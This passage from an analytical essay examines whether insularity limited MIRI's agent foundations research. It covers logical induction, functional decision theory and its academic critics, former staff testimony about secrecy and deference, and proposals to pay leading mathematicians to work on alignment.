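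Garrabrant and colleagues compared their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. The comparison is fair as a statement of their hopes, but it gives little reason to expect that logical induction will be as useful.

### The reception of logical induction

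"Logical Induction" shows a much better grasp of earlier research than the unbounded-delays paper, which MIRI had released five months before. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950 and discuss decades of later work in philosophy, logic and computer science. They credit Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock with using betting markets similarly, as a learning method, and Scott Aaronson with arguing that a theory of logical uncertainty must account for how hard things are to compute.

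Their central idea also adapts a standard argument for probability theory, that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Avoiding every such set requires knowing every logical fact, so philosophers, including Ian Hacking in 1967, had asked for a weaker condition. Logical induction supplies one by considering only the bets that an efficient program could find. Five people at one institute produced MIRI's best theorem, but they had read a wide range of outside research. If the isolation explanation were right, specialists should have found that the result was already known or flawed. The few public reactions to it include neither complaint.

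The full logical induction paper is well over a hundred pages and remains a preprint. A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared at TARK, a refereed conference on rationality and knowledge. The referees would have seen the criterion and the main results, but few academics probably had a professional reason to check all the proofs in the full paper.

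#### The 2017 grant

In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was not far below the $1.5 million a year it had decided against in 2016. The main reason for the grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. The field generally regarded this person as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Until then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

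Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, as its technical advisers' views on balance still counted against the value of MIRI's research. But it now had a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy would not normally have made such a grant because of one review, but its earlier reasons for supporting MIRI still applied. It had also made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large sum would look like a strong endorsement.

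The review shows that at least one leading researcher admired MIRI's theory, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the team lacked the ability to do first-rate work. It is weaker evidence of the field's general opinion, because Open Philanthropy had looked for a reviewer who cared about AI safety and published neither the reviewer's name nor the review.

#### Later academic work

Logical induction is about beliefs. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) proposed a similar theory for decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They were interested in agents whose surroundings may contain a description of the agent itself, as happens in game theory when each player predicts the others. In such cases, the usual assumption that an agent knows every logical fact leads to contradictions.

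In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, hypotheses play roughly the role that traders play in logical induction. Each hypothesis recommends choices and predicts the reward they will bring. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations bring the high rewards they predict. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result about the wide range of outcomes that players can settle into when they play each other repeatedly.

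Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, and Conitzer was a leading researcher on game theory in computer science. Their paper also appeared at TARK. This is good evidence that academics could build on MIRI's approach. But their co-author Demski was on MIRI's staff, and Critch had helped create the theory that he and Krueger discussed. It is harder to find people with no connection to MIRI who have developed logical induction much further.

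### Functional decision theory and Newcomb's problem

Functional decision theory (FDT) met with much more criticism, mostly from philosophers. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented it as an alternative to the two main theories of rational choice. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act that would cause the best outcome, while one following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news. An agent following FDT treats its decision procedure as a mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everyone else who computes or predicts that function.

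The usual example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and a closed box with either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1 million in the closed box if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In the table, p is the chance that the closed box is full.

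| Theory | Expected gain from the closed box only | Expected gain from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 |

A follower of CDT reasons that the predictor has already made its prediction, so p is the same whatever she does now, and taking both boxes always gains her an extra $1,000. A follower of FDT reasons that the predictor accurately modeled how she decides. Her decision and the prediction are like two calculators working on the same sum, and if one gave a different answer, so would the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. The follower of FDT therefore puts p at 99% if she takes one box and 1% if she takes both.

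EDT gives the same answer as FDT here, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two theories by imagining a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. A follower of a simple version of EDT refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT who enjoys smoking smokes, because the lesion has nothing to do with how she reasons.

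FDT grew out of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. MIRI said FDT was meant to be easier to explain than the updateless theory and to avoid some of that theory's philosophical commitments, including some that were further from mainstream decision theory. So FDT was partly an attempt to reach academics.

### Schwarz's referee report

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, explained why a philosophy journal had rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had refereed it and advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected it because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz, who considered many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts gems, agreed that the paper made a significant point and thought it could probably have been published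 after a few more rounds of work.

Schwarz also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had not discussed Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory or David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, though both closely resemble FDT. (The preprint does list an article by Gauthier among works with similar ideas.) He said they had ignored almost all the detailed versions of CDT. He also objected that they had treated cases like the smoking lesion as plain failures of EDT, although Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual. One of Schwarz's readers mentioned another forerunner, a 1991 article by John Leslie about how a person's acts can ensure what an exact copy does.

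Schwarz also found the exposition confusing, because Yudkowsky and Soares moved between asking "What would happen if I took only this box?" and asking "What would happen if FDT told people to take only this box?" If a person can see that the box is empty, the natural answer to the first question is that she would get nothing, while the answer to the second is that the predictor would probably have filled it. Schwarz advised them to drop the first question.

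A decision theorist in the same office could have pointed out most of these faults before the paper went to a journal, which supports the isolation explanation. But Yudkowsky and Soares had already received one set of comments from the journal, which had not been enough. An occasional referee's report improves a paper much less than a colleague who helps write it.

#### The missing theory of impossible suppositions

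Another of his objections was harder to answer. A mathematical function has only one output for a given problem, so a follower of FDT who asks what would happen if the output were different is supposing something mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. It would then be true that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the closed box would be empty, and also true that the closed box would contain $1 million.

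Schwarz added that the probabilities left after such a supposition would probably break the laws of probability. This undermined the claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives a version of CDT from simpler principles about preference, could easily be adapted to FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares described the main difficulty, working out what would follow if a known truth were false, as an open problem, and it had been on MIRI's agenda since 2014. MIRI also said that logical induction did not solve it, since assigning a probability to an unproved conjecture is a different task. Philosophers had no good theory of such suppositions either, so reading more of their work would not have supplied one.

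#### Where Schwarz simply disagreed

Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on future blackmailers. A follower of functional decision theory refuses, because blackmailers tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz thought it would be insane not to pay, since the blackmail is already happening. He admitted that neither side could prove its view from neutral premises, and he did not treat this disagreement as a reason against publication.

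Schwarz also questioned the claim that followers of FDT do better. In the blackmail case, they face fewer threats over a lifetime, but anyone facing one does better by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares limited the claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Schwarz replied that supporters of CDT would not call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the closed box. He thought a designer could get much of the same benefit with an agent that follows CDT but cares about others or has a vengeful streak.

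One commenter argued that if the predictors are perfect, the cases in which FDT does worse cannot arise. Schwarz replied that his predictors could make mistakes. He accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but thought it fairer to compare the theories over many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them.

### The paper with an academic co-author

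Soares had meanwhile been working on a second paper about FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. They presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle (Soares and Levinstein 2017), and a revised version came out in *The Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). According to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter*, a poll had ranked this journal second in quality in its field.

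"Cheating Death in Damascus" starts its main argument from a problem that academic philosophers were already discussing. Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted where you will be, and you will escape if you are anywhere else. In one of Levinstein and Soares's own versions, you can stay in Damascus, travel free to Aleppo, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping is worth $1,000 to you. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

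| Your choice | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

A follower of CDT treats Death's location as fixed. Wherever Death is, both cities are then better than Olympus, so the follower goes to one of them, meets Death and gets nothing. A follower of FDT expects Death to be wherever she decides to go, so she climbs Olympus and gets $500. This argument doesn't depend on the reader's view of Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have disputed for decades.

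The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also avoids some of the faults that Schwarz found in the other paper. It discusses recent versions of CDT by Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, and builds on a counterexample by Ahmed. It defines FDT with nearly the same formula as CDT and makes clear that the agent imagines a different output of her algorithm, not a different movement of her body. The abstract of the workshop version referred to "fatal counterexamples" to CDT and EDT, which the journal version changed to "counterexamples".

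Levinstein and Soares admitted that functional decision theory still lacked a full account of what follows from a false mathematical statement, or of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as linked. They argued that their cases were clear without one, and the journal accepted this. An unsolved problem therefore did not prevent publication when the rest of the argument was clear enough.

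The comparison with the rejected paper is some of the best evidence that academic contact improved MIRI's work. Both papers defend the same theory, and Soares co-wrote both. But the one he wrote with Levinstein made a narrower case, went to different referees, and may have been luckier, since leading philosophy journals accept fewer than one paper in twenty. As with Kumar and the theorem-prover paper, it is also hard to tell how much of its acceptance was due to Levinstein's academic contacts and how much to his own skill.

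### MacAskill's critique and the replies

Publication did not win over other philosophers. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a later essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, says that nearly all the analytic philosophers who sympathise with the rationalist community complain about its philosophical errors, especially in decision theory. If so, hostility to outsiders cannot fully explain FDT's poor reception.

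William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) made the fullest case against the theory. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, wrote it because Carl Shulman had suggested it as a quick way to understand why rationalists and academic decision theorists disagreed. He had read both FDT papers, the second in a revised version.

His best-known example is a choice between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking that box means burning to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago, and who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, would have put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She left a note saying that she expected this and had put the bomb there. You are the only person left alive, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

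A follower of FDT takes the left box, which holds the bomb. People who always take the left box die only if the predictor errs, while those who always take the right box pay $100 every time, so always taking the left box is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill replied that once you can see the bomb, it is too late to choose by comparing policies. He proposed as a basic principle that people who know exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

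#### When does a prediction depend on a decision?

MacAskill also pointed out that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, the predictor could do better than chance by asking people where they come from. The predictor would then not be running a copy of the person's calculation, so a follower of FDT would take both boxes. MacAskill thought this would be true of most ways of predicting people, so the theory would fail to recommend taking one box, the answer that had made it attractive.

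Levinstein and Soares accept part of this. In their manuscript, a follower of FDT takes both boxes when the predictor goes only by eye colour. But they say that if Death only looks up your location in a reliable appointment book, the book's contents do depend on your decision. They give no general test for telling such cases apart. This supports MacAskill's complaint that, under FDT, a tiny change in how a prediction is made could reverse what a person ought to do.

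MacAskill also used the calculator analogy against functional decision theory. He described a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two machines compute the same function if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different functions if it has its ordinary meaning. MacAskill argued that nothing about the machines themselves determines whether they compute the same function, and that the same is true of a person and a predictor. Answering this objection would require a theory of when two physical processes carry out the same computation, a question philosophers of computation have long debated.

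#### Demski's answer

Demski replied in the comments that MIRI had meant FDT as an umbrella term for several related theories, so some of the vagueness was deliberate. He argued that the updateless version has a clear standard, which is to pick the policy with the highest expected value according to the beliefs the agent held before seeing any evidence. In his view, anyone who describes a decision problem should also say how agents come to face it, and then judge the agents by how well they do over all the ways it could turn out. Taking the bomb is correct by this standard, because the story itself implies that things would nearly always have gone differently.

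Soares had answered an acquaintance's questions about similar cases in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). But the paper MacAskill was criticising did not include the standard Demski described, and MacAskill found its absence striking. Better exposition would have removed that part of the dispute, but it would not have settled the philosophical disagreement over whether to judge a choice by what a person knows now or by what she would have chosen in advance.

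The discussion led to one concession. Another commenter, who favoured the updateless theory, thought that a version of the bomb argument works for human beings. If the predictor's simulation of you also saw a bomb, you might be either the simulation, which has nothing to lose, or the real person, who will burn. Someone who cares only about herself, and not about her copies, then has good reason to take the right box, but the updateless theory cannot represent that kind of selfishness. The commenter did not think this mattered for designing an AI, which need not have selfish values. MIRI could have hoped for this kind of refinement from academic critics, and it came two years after Yudkowsky and Soares released their paper.

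## What staff, funders and former insiders say about insularity

People who worked at MIRI, gave it money or argued with it know things that its papers don't show, such as who talked to whom and whose opinion counted. They have mostly blamed shared assumptions, deference to the founders, secrecy and neglect of earlier research. But they seldom give examples, and nearly all of them had a stake in the answer.

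### Karnofsky's 2012 criticism

In 2012, after repeated requests, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell evaluated MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, in a long LessWrong post. He relied only on public information. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* reprints what he wrote about the organisation and its people.

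Karnofsky thought that the institute's staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. He would have counted a major award, a successful business or a clear innovation as evidence. He expected this belief to do damage, and thought it already had. When outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, it often seemed to him to blame their reasoning instead of improving its own. He thought it was too selective about whom it hired and whose feedback it took seriously, "in terms of looking for people who share its preconceptions". It also seemed less interested in engaging critics than in engaging people who were naturally drawn to it.

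He did not name anyone the institute had refused to hire for disagreeing with it. There is a better example on feedback, though from the following year, when Yudkowsky told Wei Dai that academic philosophers' failures were little evidence about his own prospects.

Karnofsky also complained that the institute published little for its size and had no clear goals to measure itself by. He saw its loss of $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget, as a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

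In his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, agreed that it had not made its arguments clear enough, that it had few impressive endorsements, and that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. But he thought rationality was only a weak predictor of success, so a lack of prizes proved little about how rational they were. He said the institute had concentrated on building a movement because a research team would need a few million dollars a year and a pool of able and altruistic people, and it had neither. He quoted the charge about selective hiring but answered only the part about rationality.

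In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser wrote that when he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not managed to either. One reader wondered whether an institute that had ignored basic books on running a nonprofit was also ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. This was a fair question about an organisation that had not consulted most of its advisers, although people can be careless about management and still be careful about mathematics.

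#### Karnofsky's change of mind

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that some community of experts had strong arguments against MIRI and hadn't bothered to state them. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) explains why he stopped believing this. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. Then Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made a case much like MIRI's, and Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He also thought MIRI had improved its operations, especially its focus.

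This removes one argument that isolation limited MIRI's research, since MIRI could not have ignored experts who did not exist. But Karnofsky was writing about the dangers of advanced AI as a whole. There were experts on much of the mathematics, as Open Philanthropy's own reviews of MIRI's papers showed that year.

### Kosoy's assessment

In December 2024, six months after the theory team left MIRI, Vanessa Kosoy replied to a LessWrong post about how to get more people to work on the hard parts of alignment. Kosoy had been a MIRI research associate working on a mathematical theory of agents, and the reply was unusually direct for someone MIRI had paid.

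Kosoy credited Yudkowsky with starting the field and MIRI with making important progress, and said she was indebted to MIRI for its support. She still thought that any serious approach to alignment depends on a mathematical theory of agents and on tools for understanding them, which agent foundations set out to create. But she also thought MIRI had "missed an opportunity to do much more". She blamed a degree of "echo-chamberism", a bias inherited from the founders, poor organisation, and insufficient engagement with earlier research, which she attributed to hubris.

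Kosoy added that MIRI had been "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers". She seems to mean that it looked for problems that suited the tools it already liked, when it should have looked for tools that suited the problem. She gave no example, but one might be the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky valued partly because it was crisp enough for other people to work on.

Kosoy also did not name any research that MIRI had neglected. The unbounded-delays paper and the rejected paper on functional decision theory both fit the charge, but the logical induction paper does not, because it discusses earlier work at length. In a 2022 discussion, another critic gave the example of Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", which the critic said academics study under a different name, Chu spaces. A Cartesian frame is a table with an agent's options along one side, the environment's along the other, and the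 resulting state of the world in each cell. The example is mistaken, because Garrabrant's 2021 paper on these frames, written with two outsiders, openly uses the mathematics of Chu spaces.

Kosoy rejected MIRI's pessimism as "unwarranted overconfidence". She said that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed and were discouraged from trying. She argued that people's poor understanding of AI and agency is a strong reason for pessimism, but also a reason to be unsure about everything, including how soon advanced AI will arrive. This is a good objection to the ability-ceiling explanation, because someone who doesn't understand a problem is in a poor position to say that nobody can solve it.

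Kosoy wanted a community with its own organisations, conferences, training programmes, academic labs and perhaps journals. It would combine mathematical theory with experiments to test it, and would engage with the rest of AI safety while remaining distinct. So she did not think MIRI's mistake was keeping apart from other researchers as such. Her proposal resembles an ordinary scientific field, in which the work's survival does not depend on morale at any one institute. She also thought most contributors should have at least doctoral-level knowledge and skills.

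### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, after turning down a machine learning job at Google. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that she did some of her best research there, including work on reflective oracles and logical induction. In 2017, MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, and many researchers began secret projects that Taylor learned almost nothing about.

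Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive instead, who could connect people doing similar work.

This is the most concrete example of secrecy in the testimony. Taylor left before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in 2018, so some restrictions predated it. They were also stricter than MIRI's published case for the policy implied, since that case was partly that researchers could share ideas freely with colleagues. A dozen researchers can form 66 pairs, and under this rule they relied on an executive to notice which pairs could help each other. An executive can match projects that look similar, but is less likely to spot an unexpected connection such as the one Jan Leike found between reflective oracles and a problem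 in game theory.

People also discouraged Taylor from writing a blog post about when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that serious public discussion would bring it sooner. In a later comment, she wrote that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017. The publication record does show a decline in number, but a policy of not publishing would cause one even if the research were going well.

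#### How colleagues and readers replied

Much of Taylor's memoir is about mental health. She had a psychotic break in October 2017 and spent time in hospital, and she thought the social environment around MIRI and CFAR had contributed. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attributed this and similar cases mainly to a separate social circle. After talking to the person at its centre, who disagreed, he added that they were still working out what had happened. Taylor answered her critics in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) and noted that her memoir's score on LessWrong had fallen from above 200 to 61 while Alexander's comment had reached 382. The votes suggest that readers found Alexander more convincing about the causes of the breakdowns, but they are not evidence about the rule against asking colleagues about their work.

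Soares did not dispute that rule in his reply. He believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, and he praised her research, but he felt she had misunderstood some of his remarks. For example, she had reported him saying that "we" must use advanced AI to create a digital copy of a human mind. He said he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and that this was his best concrete idea at the time, though he was not very confident in it. He recalled that they had regularly miscommunicated in this way before she left. Taylor thanked him and linked to his reply from her post.

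Another colleague, who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI, remembered things very differently but said this did not make Taylor's account false, because neither organisation was uniform. Someone else defended the nondisclosure policy, saying it helped researchers by letting them make their work public without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it was obviously safe.

#### Later accounts

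Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that some research should be secret, but reported a "somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive work. Demski found it hard to see how such work could have a positive impact, but thought the case for public work was also shaky.

*Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023) describes a later project, separate from the agent foundations team. Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023 in a small group that Soares loosely mentored. The group worried that it had little chance of a big success, perhaps because of inexperience, while sharing its ideas might carry a fixed risk of speeding up dangerous AI. One member used 15% as an example. To outweigh that risk, a success would have to do more than 1.5 times as much good as the acceleration would do harm if the chance of success were 10%, and more than 15 times as much if it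 were 1%. The member added that people can hardly tell 10% from 1% in such cases.

One member of the group wanted the project to become less private once it had real research directions, so that the group could get feedback on them. But Soares trusted his own judgement more than any argument the group could make, which made the question hard to discuss. His authority helped keep the project secret, which limited the feedback the group could get.

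Someone defending the arrangement said that Soares and Yudkowsky were free to work closely only with people who accepted confidentiality, and that sceptics could decline. This reasonably answers a complaint about unfairness. But people who doubted the need for secrecy would tend to stay away, so those best placed to question the policy would be absent.

### Deference and shared assumptions

Taylor also gave examples of deference to Yudkowsky. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted that AI was coming soon, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of knowing how far to trust one's own reasoning. She added that Yudkowsky would reject this argument. Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, once worried that a critic was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood this as a demand for loyalty to one leader. Salamon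 said years later that she had been concerned about the bias of only ever lowering someone's opinion of him.

Both incidents concern Yudkowsky's authority on strategy. Nobody has named a theorem or line of research that MIRI dropped because he disliked it. The team's best theorem came from Garrabrant when he was new to the staff, so junior researchers could at least sometimes pursue their own ideas a long way.

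People at MIRI told Taylor that it could outpace everyone else because it was "actually trying" and others weren't. She thought such stories about being rare make a group more insular and less inclined to learn from others. Her example was that nobody there, as far as she knew, thought Kant was worth reading for their research. The example is weak because few computer scientists read Kant, and she did not say which of MIRI's problems he would have helped with.

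Taylor was more persuasive on how people came to share assumptions. Yudkowsky's essays attracted her partly because they contained several ideas she had already reached on her own, including the view that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. No one had to impose these views on her, and someone who found them wrong would have had less reason to apply. She also suspected that MIRI would not have hired her if she had been more inclined to trust her own judgement over an organisation's, but this was a guess about other people's decisions.

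One reader of the exchange with Soares thought MIRI's public role made this worse. In this reader's view, researchers should keep asking whether there is an easier way to solve alignment, which conflicts with an advocate's aim of convincing people that it is extremely hard. Staff may hesitate to ask that question when their leaders are known for saying there is no easier way. Someone replied that MIRI was plainly not an advocacy group, because it had said almost nothing in public for four years.

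#### Founder effects

Wei Dai is more specific than Kosoy about what the field inherited from Yudkowsky. Dai's list includes the plan to build a safe AI before anyone else builds an unsafe one, the belief that decision theory is the most important open philosophical problem for AI safety, and the belief that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs but philosophical problems are not that hard. Dai admitted benefiting from some of these beliefs because they made Dai's own ideas about decision theory seem central.

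The last belief, that philosophical problems are fairly easy, could have harmed the research directly, because a team that holds it will expect to solve those problems as it goes and will see little need for philosophers. MIRI did work with the philosopher Ben Levinstein, so the belief did not rule out collaboration altogether.

Dai repeated the criticism in the comments on *What just happened a retrospective of AI alignment*, a recent essay by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo mostly blamed the field's present troubles on outside pressure, bad incentives and a wish to conform to mainstream machine learning. Dai replied that the early rationalists, whose clarity Ngo admired, had planned to build a safe AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo thought Dai was probably overstating how far MIRI had meant to build such a system itself. Karnofsky's recollections support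 Dai here. He wrote in 2016 that MIRI's staff had seemed in earlier years to consider this a real possibility. But if Ngo is right that conformity has damaged alignment research, closer ties to the mainstream would have harmed MIRI's work in some ways as well as helped it.

### Whether MIRI could have trained more theorists

In 2020 Soares could not say why the programme MIRI began in 2017 had failed. Others have suggested that progress was slow because MIRI stayed small, and that it stayed small because nobody knows how to train people for this kind of research. This argument came up in early 2022, after a post on the Alignment Forum complained that the research was hard to get into. According to the post, a newcomer needed savings for 3 to 12 months of unpaid study, and someone who failed would have gained few skills useful for other work.

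An alignment researcher replied that these difficulties came from the work itself. MIRI had tried internships and workshops, "and the yields just weren't that great". The field was pre-paradigmatic, so it had no standard textbooks or suitable doctorate. Most researchers in it thought that most of the others were going about it all wrong. Newcomers had to find a new approach and work out how to evaluate it. The job required the same skills, so an easier route in might select the wrong people. The researcher knew of nobody who had taught these skills at scale, but was trying to do so.

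This defence has some merit, but it doesn't show that MIRI's methods were the best available. The researcher gave no figures for how many people MIRI's programmes had trained or what became of them. Given where MIRI recruited, a poor yield is also weak evidence of how established logicians or probability theorists would have done. The original post pointed out that some of the obstacles favour people who have savings or live near San Francisco, rather than people who are good at finding new approaches. Philosophy also lacks agreed methods, but it teaches students by having them read a wide range of views.

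Another participant, who strongly favoured agent foundations, had urged people at MIRI to set up something like a doctoral apprenticeship and found "not much interest". The reason was unclear, but it was probably not a lack of money, since MIRI had enough that year to skip its fundraiser. This participant also recalled a session at an effective altruism conference with about twelve tables for different AI safety topics. Nearly all were full, but only two people sat at the agent foundations table. Either few people wanted to do the work or few had a way into it, and an apprenticeship might have helped MIRI find out which.

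### Hindsight, loyalty and grievance

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was always likely once one knows it happened. People who know that MIRI gave up on agent foundations will find it easy to remember its oddities as causes of failure. If the work had succeeded, they might have praised its independence and single-mindedness. People may also keep criticism private for years out of loyalty, or see an ordinary disagreement as part of a pattern because they hold a grievance.

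| Witness | Date | Position | What might have influenced the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2012 | Outside evaluator | Disagreed with MIRI's view of AI risk |
| Muehlhauser | 2012 | Executive director | Wanted to keep donors, but could blame earlier managers |
| Karnofsky | 2016 | Head of a grantmaker | Had grown closer to the effective altruism community |
| Taylor | 2021 | Former researcher | A painful departure, and memories four years old |
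| Soares | 2021 | Executive director | Was defending himself and MIRI |
| Kwa | 2023 | Former researcher | Had disagreed with MIRI's leaders about privacy |
| Demski | 2024 | Departing researcher | Was seeking funding for further research |
| Kosoy | 2024 | Former research associate | Gratitude to MIRI, and a research programme of her own to promote |

Kosoy said that loyalty had mostly made her uncomfortable criticising MIRI while it was paying her, although MIRI had never pressed her to keep quiet, and that she still found criticising it unnerving. Other people on MIRI's payroll may have felt the same, so the scarcity of criticism from staff before 2024 is not good evidence that they were content.

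Testimony is most credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. Muehlhauser had no reason to invent the story about the neglected advisers. Despite her complaints, Taylor did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, and had no reason to think either would have been better for her intellectually. Her view counts against the idea that a researcher like her would clearly have done better in academia.

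Karnofsky criticized MIRI in 2012, when it had hardly begun its agent foundations research. His criticism therefore wasn't shaped by hindsight about that research, but it also can't explain how the research went. His post was widely read on LessWrong, where Taylor and Kosoy later published their own criticisms. Their agreement with him about insularity may be partly due to his post, which affects how much weight their accounts deserve.

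## Whether hiring leading mathematicians would have helped

People who think MIRI hired from too narrow a pool often suggest Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2006. In 2021 and 2022, several people on LessWrong and related sites argued that somebody should offer Tao and other mathematicians of his standing millions of dollars to work on alignment. If such newcomers had quickly surpassed MIRI's staff, it would now be hard to dispute that narrow hiring had limited MIRI's research.

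### The proposal

Colbourn (2023) developed the idea in the most detail in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*. He suggested offering $5 million for a year's work. The offer could go to every Fields medallist, or to anyone a panel of leading alignment researchers would pick for a "dream team" and who was otherwise unlikely to join the field.

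Fellows would start with a two-week retreat, and could bring their families. They would spend one week reading and the other talking to alignment researchers, and those who became interested would take a sabbatical from their universities. If Tao got $10 million, UCLA might get $5 million for giving him leave. The fellows would work unsupervised, because Colbourn expected them to be cleverer than any potential supervisor.

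The case for trying this is that $5 million is a low price for even a small chance of a breakthrough if misaligned AI could kill everyone. An offer that Tao turns down costs almost nothing. Colbourn also wanted evidence on whether people of this rank could make progress on alignment. Nobody knew, and a few trial years would have begun to show it.

MIRI could not have paid for such a fellowship by itself during most of its agent foundations research. It spent about $3.5 million in all of 2018, less than the price of one fellowship. Some people in these discussions believed MIRI had billions, apparently because donors in effective altruism had reportedly committed about $46 billion by 2021. So if not making the offer was a mistake, it was mostly the large donors' mistake.

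A refusal might also do more harm than the proposal assumes. In June 2022 a LessWrong user drafted an email to Tao and asked for comments. Readers pointed out that famous mathematicians get many letters from cranks, and that each clumsy approach would make the next one less likely to succeed. In an earlier discussion, someone had warned that academics may see a very large offer as a bribe and avoid whoever made it.

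### Who made offers, and to whom

Many people have claimed that this approach was tried and failed, but few of them have named anyone who received an offer.

| Approach | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, talks to Tao about AI safety | Hassabis's own account on a podcast in March 2022 | A conversation, with no sign of a job offer |
| Colbourn asks funders and institutions to run a fellowship | Colbourn's own account | Nobody tried even the two-week retreat |
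| A LessWrong user plans to email Tao | The user's public draft, June 2022 | The user left it to someone better placed, and nobody reported a result |
| Someone considers contacting Maxim Kontsevich, another Fields medallist | A comment on the same draft | Unknown |
| MIRI tries paying university professors | A remark by Yudkowsky, without names or sums | "Doesn't particularly work", in his words |
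| Various people offer leading academics over $500,000 a year | An online comment, without names | Academics frequently refused |
| Open Philanthropy pays eminent academics to work on alignment | Second-hand reports in an online discussion | Supposedly a failure |

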